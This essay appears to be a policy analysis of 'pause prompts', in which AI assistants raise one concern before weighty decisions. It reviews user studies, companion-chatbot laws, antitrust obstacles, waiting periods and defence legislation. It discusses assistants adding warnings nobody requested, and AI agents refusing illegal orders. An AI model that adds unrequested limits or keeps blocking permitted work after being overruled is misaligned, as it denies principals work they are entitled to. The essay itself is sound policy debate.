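Chen and Gero had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six awkward ones. One of the six only asked questions, another required messages of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as it received, and a third hid its answer again after 15 seconds. All six increased workload and frustration. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the slowest of the others. On average, writing with any of the six took longer than writing with no chatbot.

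People also benefited from the extra work. With all six chatbots, they felt more strongly that the writing was their own. After using the chatbot that asked questions, they could recall about 78% of what they had written, compared with 38% after using the ordinary chatbot.

Participants' willingness to make the effort depended on what they got back. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another padded messages with strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and a third pasted in the chatbot's own earlier text. A pause prompt that made an executive write a justification before continuing would encourage the same tricks, and the executive could have another assistant write the justification.

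A normal pause prompt takes much less effort than any of these designs, but it should still be short. Forethought's ideal answer to the AI company's chief executive covers half a dozen points, which is a lot for someone in a hurry. The assistant could give the most important point in two or three sentences and offer the rest.

### Waiting is not the same as thinking

Chen and Gero considered making people wait a long time for an answer, but dropped the idea because it risked feeling like a punishment. People may also not use the wait to think. Su, Rimell and colleagues tested this in *Who Thinks First?* (2026). Their 398 participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week and then looked for errors in AI-written passages.

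One group had an ordinary chatbot. A second group had a chatbot that would discuss the essay from the start but would write text only after the user's draft contained a position and an argument for it. A third group could have the chatbot write text starting at times copied from the second group, regardless of what they had written. A fourth group worked without AI.

| Average per person | Ordinary chatbot | Writing function available after progress | Writing function available after a set time |
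|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing the essay | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes checking the passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Total minutes | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

People who had to make progress first spent longer writing than those with the ordinary chatbot, but they made up the time later and were about as accurate at judging the passages. They reported more effort (5.15 compared with 4.47 on a seven-point scale) but not significantly more frustration or disruption. Fewer than half of those who gained access to the writing function used it.

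The set delay was less precise. When it ended, 38 of 60 people still had no position supported by an argument, and 16 hadn't written anything. The comparison between the two delayed groups is rough, because Su and colleagues recruited the third group later and a software fault left 14 of its members without the writing function.

A pause prompt can't withhold help in this way, but it can suggest something to think about instead of a delay. "Write down what would make you call this off" gives a principal a more specific task than "sleep on it", and it may take only five minutes.

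### Taking no for an answer

A prompt that returns each time the principal dismisses it is harder to ignore, but that doesn't make it more persuasive. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) studied an AI agent that guided young adults through four days of career reflection. In a randomised trial, people who used the agent ended more doubtful about their plans and less committed to them than people who answered nearly the same questions on a written form, though the differences were very small (a standardised coefficient of 0.04 for doubt).

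Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conversations. The form had presented each decision once, but when people declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of them then made a choice, but worded it less firmly than other people did. These choices averaged 3.82 on a five-point certainty scale, compared with about 4.3 for the rest.

Among the 107 people with complete data, those the agent pressed most often were the most doubtful at the end. This is only a correlation, and undecided people would naturally be asked more questions and have more doubts. Nepal and colleagues still advise designers to limit how often an agent asks for a decision, and to have it accept when someone declines to make one.

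A pause prompt pushes people to wait instead of deciding, and it may be meant to create a little doubt. But people in the trial gave in to the agent without sounding convinced, which is some reason to expect little from nagging. An executive who agrees to consult the board just to stop the prompts will probably treat the consultation as a formality.

A "not this time" button would let principals skip one pause prompt without turning the prompts off for good, which might suit many of them. When Kovacs and colleagues let 644 HabitLab users say how long the program should remember their latest choice, the most common answer was to have no intervention on this visit but to be asked again on the next.

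### A useful next step

Twitter's pause prompt let people edit a reply as well as send or cancel it. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 of the revisions and found that 37 were less offensive than the original. Another 23 had no real change, and 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. So only about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply.

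Pause prompts could easily produce the same kind of cosmetic change. If an assistant suggests a second opinion, an executive can ask a loyal deputy. It would be better to suggest getting information the executive doesn't control, such as an independent cost estimate or a competitor's own account of its rumoured plans.

The principal should also be able to check the assistant's concern quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. A director can confirm in a minute that a savings estimate came only from the team promoting the deal, but might need weeks to check a warning that "this strategy may be overconfident."

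An assistant can also look for what the principal has left out. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an agent for people facing big life decisions. It sorts their thoughts into internal ones (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people) and ones drawn from past experience, with a further category for anything else. It then gives each category *k* a score:

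*S<sub>k</sub>* = Σ (1 + *E<sub>i</sub>*)

The sum runs over the thoughts in the category, and *E<sub>i</sub>* is the number of supporting details the user has given for thought *i*. Suppose an executive considering a merger lists three external considerations with five supporting details between them, one feeling with no details, and nothing from experience. The scores are 8, 1 and 0. To broaden the discussion, the agent asks about the category with the lowest score, here experience, so it might ask how the company's last merger turned out. At other times it asks the user to develop a thought that has little support.

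Tarvirdians and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that used the same language model and had the same general aims but kept no scores. The 128 participants, all facing real decisions, rated the first agent as better support for reflection that combines reasoning, emotion and intuition. At least half had initially rated the clarity of their decision at 4 or more out of 5, so the agent didn't appeal only to people who were badly confused. But the participants had volunteered for a study of reflection, and both agents asked questions, so a developer can't tell from the result whether people would have preferred no questions at all.

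### Do the people who need prompts accept them?

In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool that sometimes hid every second word of its ideas, revealed them slowly or turned them into obscure metaphors. Most found at least some of these changes useful, and one called the experience liberating. Two rejected them, including a designer who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when the tool worked normally. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it, as critics of pause prompts fear.

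Six people are too few to establish this, and Twitter's much larger experiment suggests the opposite. People who went on to trigger five or more prompts cancelled their first prompted reply as often as people who triggered only one. The results may differ because Twitter's message took a second to dismiss and left the reply intact, whereas Kocaballi and colleagues' tool spoiled the work the designers had asked for. Reluctant people may therefore tolerate a light prompt.

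Twitter's users didn't become less active, either. Those who could get prompts posted an average of 201 replies during the experiment, compared with 199 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their offensive replies fell by 6.4%. But people who left Twitter lost their followers. AI assistants are easier to leave, so prompts might drive away more of their users.

### Choosing the prompts in advance

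People seem to accept friction more easily when they have chosen it. The app one sec interrupts users when they open social media apps they have picked. It shows a message, makes them wait briefly and lets them change their minds. TIME reported more than 250,000 downloads.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. When they tried to open a social media app, they closed it again 36% of the time on average. TIME gives a total reduction of 57%. If that figure refers to how often people actually got into the apps, their attempts must also have fallen by about a third, since 0.64 × 0.67 is about 0.43. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes another field study of one sec, in which people used Instagram less and felt more in control without becoming noticeably frustrated.

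*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that interrupts people when they reach time limits they have set. Users spent less time on their most problematic social media apps, but they did not gain significantly more confidence in their self-control.

People who can choose friction can also drop it. HabitLab's stricter interventions worked better, with a typical visit to Facebook lasting 199 seconds with no intervention and 135 with a hard one. Most new users asked for at least some intervention. But among the 1,240 who made at least 200 choices about how strict HabitLab should be, 73% were choosing no intervention by the 200th. *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which tested phone settings that people could easily turn off, likewise found that old habits returned after a few days.

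An individual principal who turns on pause prompts in January may therefore have turned them off before a crisis in September. An organisation can avoid this by having several people adopt the prompts while nothing is at stake and letting none of them remove the prompts alone.

### A board and a takeover bid

Suppose that in January a manufacturing company's board adopts the following rule for the company's AI assistant:

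- When anyone asks for help with an acquisition worth more than $100 million, the assistant adds one pause prompt.
- The prompt names the assumption on which the price most depends and suggests a check that fits the timetable.
- The user can dismiss the prompt, and the assistant then finishes the work.
- The prompt and the user's reply go into the board's papers.
- Only a majority of the board can change the rule, and the IT department needs two directors' approval to alter the setting.

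In September a competitor with a market value of $1.5 billion comes up for sale. The chief executive wants to offer $2.1 billion before another bidder does. On Tuesday the executive asks the assistant to write the proposal that the board will vote on that Friday.

The offer is $600 million above the market price. The team working on the deal expects it to save $80 million a year and values those savings at ten times that, or $800 million, so the company would gain $200 million. The assistant writes the proposal and adds that the deal loses money if the savings are below $60 million a year. It points out that nobody outside the team has checked the estimate, and offers to draft a request asking the finance department to check it by Thursday.

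Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the savings will be only $50 million a year. The deal would then lose $100 million, so a check that reliably discovered this would be worth:

0.2 × $100 million = $20 million

If the check delayed the offer and made the company five percentage points more likely to lose a good deal to the other bidder, the delay would cost:

0.05 × 0.8 × $200 million = $8 million

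The check is worth making. But if the delay raised the chance of losing the deal by 15 percentage points, its expected cost would be $24 million, and the chief executive would be right to dismiss the prompt. Executives may know far more than the assistant about how close the other bidder is, which is a good reason to leave the decision to them.

The executive may also resent this prompt less than one that appeared without warning. The board agreed to it eight months earlier, before anyone had a deal to defend, and it applies to every large bid, so it doesn't imply that this executive is careless.

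Keeping a record gives the executive a reason to avoid the company's assistant, much as some companies avoid auditors who may report bad news. The executive can discuss the bid with another assistant on a phone, but if that assistant also writes the proposal, the board's papers will lack the prompt that the rule requires, and a director may ask why.

Boards would also have to make sure the prompts appear. The career agent that Nepal and colleagues studied had instructions to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of its messages, compared with 1.1% for an earlier version without that instruction. More than half of the people in the main study never received a challenge. Nepal and colleagues suggest giving a second model the sole job of raising one counterpoint per session, and counting how many it delivers. A board could also run last year's bids through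 the assistant and read its responses.

A ministry could adopt a similar rule for decisions such as emergency purchases or new surveillance powers. Since a minister can usually overrule officials, it would be safer for a body outside the ministry, such as the cabinet office, to control the setting. The rule would also need a quick way to suspend the prompts in a real emergency, perhaps for 48 hours if two people agree.

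Researchers don't seem to have tested such commitments in boards or ministries, where the commitments could fail too. Directors may tire of the prompts, as HabitLab's users tired of its interventions. A founder who controls most of the votes can remove the prompts at any time.

### When the principal is determined

The features that make a pause prompt welcome also make it easy to ignore. Twitter users usually dismissed their prompts, and those users had much less at stake than a chief executive in the middle of a takeover.

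Suppose the executive in the example will earn a $20 million bonus if the deal goes through, and will have retired before anyone can measure the savings. The executive may understand the assistant's warning and still dismiss it. The prompt can then help only if the directors read it on Friday and are willing to act on it. If they usually approve whatever the executive proposes, they will probably approve this bid too.

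The board could instead refuse to vote on any large bid that comes without an independent estimate of the savings. The executive would find this much harder to get around. But the rule would govern what the directors approve, and it would work just as well if the executive used a compliant assistant or none at all.

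## Could laws or agreements close the way out?

A board can refuse to vote on a takeover bid that lacks an independent estimate, but it can't make other companies do the same. A wider rule would need a law or an agreement among suppliers. The rule could require every assistant to urge pauses, which would leave principals who dislike being urged to pause with no compliant assistant to switch to. Or it could put a duty on decision-makers, whichever assistant they use.

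### Break reminders for companion chatbots

California and New York already require some interruptions from companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to remind that user, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), doesn't mention breaks. It requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours as it continues.

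New York's rule protects users of all ages, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out. An earlier draft of California's bill, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have given every user the three-hourly notice, but legislators later narrowed it to known minors. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, people injured by a violation can sue.

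Researchers don't seem to have measured whether these reminders lead anyone to stop. Many conversations presumably end within three hours, and people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes, as Twitter's users partly did with its prompts.

The reminders are also much easier to regulate than pause prompts. Software can send them at set intervals, and an official can check them by timing them. A law on pause prompts would have to define a weighty decision, and an official would have to judge whether an assistant should have recognised one. Suppliers that feared fines would probably prompt too often.

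The two laws also leave out the assistants that matter most here. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, New York's excludes systems that a business uses only for customer service, internal purposes or employee productivity, and those that mainly provide research or technical assistance. California has similar exclusions. A chief executive asking the company's assistant about a merger would therefore get no reminder in either state. Legislators could write a law for workplace assistants, but employers, who have political influence, would oppose it.

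An American law would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses state plain facts, such as that a chatbot isn't human. But "Show this to your board first" is advice, and a supplier could argue that the government may not force it to give advice it disagrees with. A political objection is that a government that can require assistants to question a merger might also require them to question a strike or a protest.

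### Where the users of adult websites went

A duty on all suppliers has little effect if people can easily reach one that ignores it. American age-verification laws for pornographic websites have tested this. Louisiana's took effect on 1 January 2023, and by January 2026, 25 states had such laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version 6–3 in June 2025.

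Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to compare each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of other states whose searches had previously followed the same pattern. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51% lower than the comparison predicted. Searches for XVideos, the largest site that didn't comply, were 48.1% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state or country, were 23.6% higher.

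The first two percentages don't cancel out, because they start from different totals. Suppose people in a state had searched for Pornhub 100 times a day and XVideos 50 times. They would then make 51 fewer searches for Pornhub and only 24 more for XVideos. The other 27 would have gone elsewhere or stopped. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, since regular visitors can type in the address.

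Pornhub's response probably increased the displacement. It blocked visitors from most of the states concerned instead of checking their ages, and *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites a report that it was blocking 23 states by February 2026. Many people switched because the site had shut them out, and we can't tell from the figures how many would have accepted an age check. People may accept a pause prompt more readily because they don't have to show ID.

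*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* suggests that some users moved to adult forums on Reddit, which these state laws don't cover, though this is inferred from the laws' scope rather than measured. A law on pause prompts could have the same weakness. If it covered only "decision-support assistants", a director could ask a programming agent instead, which would probably answer just as well.

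VPNs weaken any rule that applies only in some places. When *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites, only one appeared to block VPN traffic, and two more checked ages wherever the visitor seemed to be. On the other sites, a visitor could avoid the check by using a VPN to appear to be in a country that doesn't require one.

Leading AI suppliers should be easier to control than adult websites. There are only a few, and the largest can't ignore a fine because they have offices, data centres and big customers in the United States. If a law bound all of them, American principals could switch only to small suppliers, foreign ones or open-weight models, the best of which were about three months behind the leading models in December 2026. They would lose more quality than people do when moving from one video site to another, so displacement would probably be smaller.

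### Models that nobody operates

The companion laws regulate the operator, the business that provides the chatbot. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer either has no operator or is their own operator. Legislators could require developers to train pause prompts into a model before releasing it, but users could remove them, and the developer may be in another country.

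Courts may be able to hold developers liable for harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that three teenagers in Tennessee added Stability AI, the maker of the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant in a lawsuit over sexually explicit images of children. They say that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's tools. Liability suits a missing pause prompt much less well, because the claimant would have to blame the developer for someone else's removal of advice that the user could have ignored anyway.

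A law could also apply to the companies that host open models. This would cover many users, but not a firm or ministry that rents a whole server and installs the model itself.

Governments can more easily decide what their own staff use. The defence authorisation act for 2026 bans government use of certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A legislature could likewise require officials' AI assistants to include prompts to pause, whether the models' weights are open or closed.

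Trying to close every remaining gap could do more damage than the gaps do. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers who want age checks to work will be tempted to ban VPNs and the anonymous browsing network Tor, or to stop people installing open-source software. Some lawmakers are already discussing VPN bans, though many employees need VPNs to connect to their employer's systems. The equivalent for pause prompts would be requiring a licence to run a language model. That is a very heavy restriction for a message people can dismiss in two seconds, and it would leave AI in the hands of the governments and large companies whose decisions most need questioning.

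### What suppliers would have to agree on

Suppliers could act without waiting for a law. For example, five of them could agree that their assistants would raise at least one relevant concern about certain decisions, such as large takeovers or the use of force, and then finish the work.

Anyone drafting a law or agreement would first have to decide whether customers could switch off the prompts to pause. If customers could, the rule would do little to stop determined principals from avoiding the prompts. If they couldn't, the rule would have to cover the specialised models that suppliers build for governments, and perhaps those that suppliers use internally, because important principals would otherwise ask for one of these.

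They would also need a way to catch cheats. Suppose each of the five suppliers earns $100 million a year from customers who hate pause prompts. Those customers have little reason to move while all five keep to the agreement, but if one supplier quietly drops the prompts, it could win up to $400 million a year from the others. So an outside body would have to test the assistants regularly with realistic requests, including the versions of the assistants that large customers get, and failing would have to carry a penalty.

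### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal without this weighing, including agreements between competitors to limit output.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers whether AI companies could agree to temporarily stop developing more capable models, a much bigger step than agreeing on pause prompts. A company that stops on its own runs little legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A formal agreement to stop could count as a limit on output, which courts would condemn without considering its benefits. Companies could more easily defend separate contracts with the same auditor,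 who would test models and trigger the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's products.

The terms that would make such an agreement work, such as verification and penalties for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists. A pact on pause prompts would face a milder form of this problem. A court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason because the suppliers would keep developing and selling their assistants, but they would still have agreed not to offer something that some customers want.

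Good intentions might not protect them. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists said insurers might use the X-rays to make bad decisions about patients' care, but the Court rejected this justification. Felstead cites an earlier case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

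AI companies have already been sued over much looser cooperation. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown to make AI safer, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of all paying customers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object only to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself.

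The plaintiffs may well lose, since four executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. But customers who dislike pause prompts could make a similar complaint about an agreed minimum. The agreement's whole purpose would be to leave them without an alternative, and antitrust law exists largely to protect alternatives. Felstead notes that companies also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states, so the risk alone may deter them.

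### Should AI companies get an exemption?

In the same essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting safety work. Earlier in the year, before further negotiations, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

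The proposed antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for regulation and an exemption at once (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from a very different political position, call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

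Antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Pause prompts could be misused this way if large suppliers agreed on a testing regime that a new company couldn't afford.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department restarted the programme on 8 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). It issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together on protective equipment. ProMarket notes that a letter doesn't rule out later enforcement. It wouldn't stop subscribers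 from suing either. Just Security objects that the process often takes months, too long for urgent security work. The delay matters less for pause prompts, because suppliers could keep their current assistants while they waited.

Another contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's discussion suggested a standard-setting organisation. It could define a good pause prompt and publish a test for it, and each supplier could decide independently whether to meet the standard. Boards and ministries that wanted the prompts could then ask for assistants that meet it. Because the standard would be voluntary, it would carry less legal risk than a pact, but it also wouldn't stop a principal from buying an assistant that doesn't meet it.

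A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring, a point Felstead makes about pauses in development. But displacement and open-weight models would weaken such a law. Neither a statute nor a pact would easily bind a Chinese developer that gives its weights away.

### Making the decision-maker wait

A law can avoid these problems by regulating the decision instead of the assistant. American companies already have to wait, usually for 30 days, before completing a large merger. The wait gives officials time to examine the deal, and the companies can't shorten it by changing their bank, law firm or AI assistant.

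Handgun sales provide some of the best evidence that a compulsory delay can change what people do. Many American states have at some time made buyers wait several days before collecting a handgun. Someone who wants a gun in a moment of rage or despair may feel differently by then. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimates the effect of these laws using every change in them since 1970.

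They compared changes in gun deaths in states that introduced or dropped a waiting period with changes elsewhere over the same years. Suppose two groups of states each have 6 gun homicides a year per 100,000 people. One group introduces a waiting period and its rate falls to 4.5, while the other group's rate falls to 5.4 without one. Judging by the second group, the first group's rate would have fallen to 5.4 anyway, so the estimated effect of the waiting period is the remaining 0.9, a reduction of about 17%.

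Luca and colleagues' actual estimate for gun homicides was also a reduction of about 17%. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on what else the analysis took into account. They calculated that waiting periods were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 jurisdictions that had them, and would prevent another 910 if every other state adopted one.

States that choose a waiting period may differ from others in ways that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from 1994 to 1998 on states that lacked their own system of checks. Those states hadn't chosen the delay, and their gun homicides fell by a similar amount. But the Act also introduced background checks, and their effect is hard to separate completely from that of the wait.

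Another study, by Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), found that delays in buying handguns reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5% but had no statistically significant effect on homicides. The evidence is therefore stronger for suicide than for homicide. People often attempt suicide within hours or even minutes of deciding to.

Handgun buyers can't easily avoid a waiting period by driving to another state, because federal law forbids dealers to sell handguns to out-of-state residents, although private sales are a loophole in many states. But a user can switch to a different AI assistant by opening a browser tab. This is a good reason to attach the waiting period to signing a contract or issuing an order, which the principal can't do through another supplier.

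Even so, most weighty decisions aren't much like an impulsive gun purchase. A chief executive has often wanted a merger for months and will still want it next week. The executive may spend the extra days lobbying directors rather than reconsidering. In Su and colleagues' experiment, many people let a set delay pass without developing an argument. Waiting periods seem better suited to decisions that leaders make in anger or under sudden pressure, such as dismissing an official or retaliating against a rival. But some of those decisions can't wait, so a country under attack needs an exception, and whoever can declare an emergency can use it to avoid the waiting period.

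### Second signatures

Unlike a delay alone, requiring a second signature adds another person's judgment, but that person may also block good decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry makes 100 weighty decisions a year, of which 10 are bad. A second signatory who blocks 40% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones will stop four bad decisions and four or five good ones. That is worthwhile if bad decisions do much more harm than good ones bring benefit. But if the minister can dismiss the signatory, the signatory may block almost none of the bad decisions.

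The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before forces use it, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

But when there is an "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements, so the department can exempt itself. Some flexibility is reasonable, since troops may need a defence against a new kind of drone before two rounds of review can finish.

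### A record of overridden warnings

Congress has responded with Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date. The notice also comes after the decision, when the weapon may already be in use. Still, the official who asks for a waiver knows that members of Congress will read the reason, which might discourage weak reasons.

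Similar records could support pause prompts if the law were worded carefully. If it required a record only when an assistant had objected, principals could avoid the paperwork by using one that never objects. The law should instead require a record for every decision of a certain kind, with the strongest known objection and the reason for going ahead. A candid assistant would then be useful for finding that objection.

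Such a law could bind the heads of AI companies, who can get a compliant assistant more easily than anyone else. If a chief executive continued training a model after the safety team recommended stopping, the law could require the executive to give the board the team's recommendation and a written answer to it within a week. The executive would still owe the board that answer even after retraining all the company's assistants to be more compliant. This assumes that the safety team dares to make a recommendation and that at least one director is willing to press the executive about it.

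People may also fill in the form without thinking. After a few months, many would probably write that management had considered the risks and judged them acceptable. Lawyers might tell executives to keep serious doubts out of the record in case a court sees it, which would make the record less honest than a private conversation. A rule limited to a few decisions a year, with named readers who can ask questions, would be less likely to have these problems.

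### AI that refuses to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings, especially government. Agents are systems that can carry out computer-based work by themselves. An agent that obeys every order could become what the paper calls an "AI henchman", willing to commit crimes for whoever it serves.

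O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals translated a few rules into code, but current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on the agents. They compare this to the legal invention of corporate personhood, though an agent could have duties without a person's rights.

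A law-following AI agent would refuse to help a president arrest opponents without legal grounds or help an executive falsify accounts. If the law required all AI agents used by government to meet this standard, switching suppliers wouldn't help officials avoid these refusals.

A requirement that AI agents refuse illegal acts would not cover decisions that are lawful but reckless. A company can legally overpay for a competitor, a prime minister can call a disastrous early election, and in most places an AI company can keep training a model that shows signs of deception. An agent would have no illegal act to refuse in these cases, so pause prompts would still be useful.

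The proposal is also hardest to apply where powerful people disagree about what the law means. Serious lawyers in the Obama administration disagreed about whether the Libya campaign counted as "hostilities". An agent that refused any order that might be illegal would make governing very difficult, but one that accepted any plausible legal argument would help a leader with a clever lawyer. The agent could follow the courts, but they often rule months or years later. And in a country with cruel laws, an agent that follows them rigorously could be worse than a human official who chooses not to enforce them.

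### A state that writes its own rules

A government can impose legal limits on companies, but limits on its own conduct depend on its willingness to accept them. In the United States, Congress writes the laws and the executive carries them out, so Congress can try to restrain the executive. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill, is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' versions of the 2027 bill partly as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

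Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by 15 October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

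| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, Section 1061 | The Pentagon reports waivers of its autonomous weapons review to Congress | Law |
| 2026 act, Section 1533 | The Pentagon assesses its major AI systems against a common standard | Law; assessments due by January 2028 |
| House version of the 2027 bill | The Pentagon updates its policy within a year and identifies the commanders responsible for each use of force | Passed by the House |
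| Senate version of the 2027 bill | Operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and it keeps records of how it selects targets | Passed by committee |
| Senator Gillibrand's separate bill | No AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons | Introduced on 2 June |

The Senate committee's text is the more detailed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a database of failures and near misses. The text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Republicans accepted it into the draft. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those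 in other Democratic senators' proposals.

These measures deal with weapons and procurement, and none of them would make an assistant question a defence secretary's plan. The closest is the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which an officer could arguably meet by approving whatever a compliant assistant recommends.

Section 1533 may be of limited use for testing whether military assistants give candid advice, because it defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and leaves out systems that the Pentagon uses only for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful models, in the most consequential roles, may have only a few users. A model that advises a defence secretary and twenty aides could therefore go unassessed.

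In a national security memorandum of 5 June, the president ordered the Pentagon to review its purchasing so that it can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". That will also make it easier for officials to ask a different model if one urges them to pause.

### Who could enforce rules on the Pentagon?

Congress can call hearings, demand briefings and refuse to fund a programme, but these powers depend on members knowing what to ask about. The 2026 act also told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, whose tasks include a strategy for keeping "appropriate human decision-making". By 30 June, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had done so, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The law didn't require the Pentagon to tell anyone. One senator, Jim Banks, had written to Hegseth to ask for a briefing.

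Under the Senate text, the Pentagon's own testing office would check that autonomous systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An inspector inside a department can see secret systems that outsiders can't, but the department's leaders can leave the inspector without staff.

Courts would probably play a small part. People can usually sue only if they have been injured, and it is hard to say who is injured when a general's AI assistant fails to suggest a second opinion. Judges are also reluctant to interfere with military decisions, as the D.C. Circuit showed when it upheld the exclusion of Anthropic.

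Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of the weapons directive into law so that the Pentagon couldn't rewrite it alone. The law could perhaps keep a power to waive the directive. The Senate text includes nothing about what would happen to the existing waiver. Congress could let the Pentagon waive the rules for, say, 14 days and require approval from outside the department for anything longer. A commander could then respond to an emergency at once, but the exemption couldn't become permanent without outside approval.

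They also suggest letting the new rules expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them as the technology changes. But this would help an administration that dislikes the rules, because its allies in Congress could end them just by blocking their renewal.

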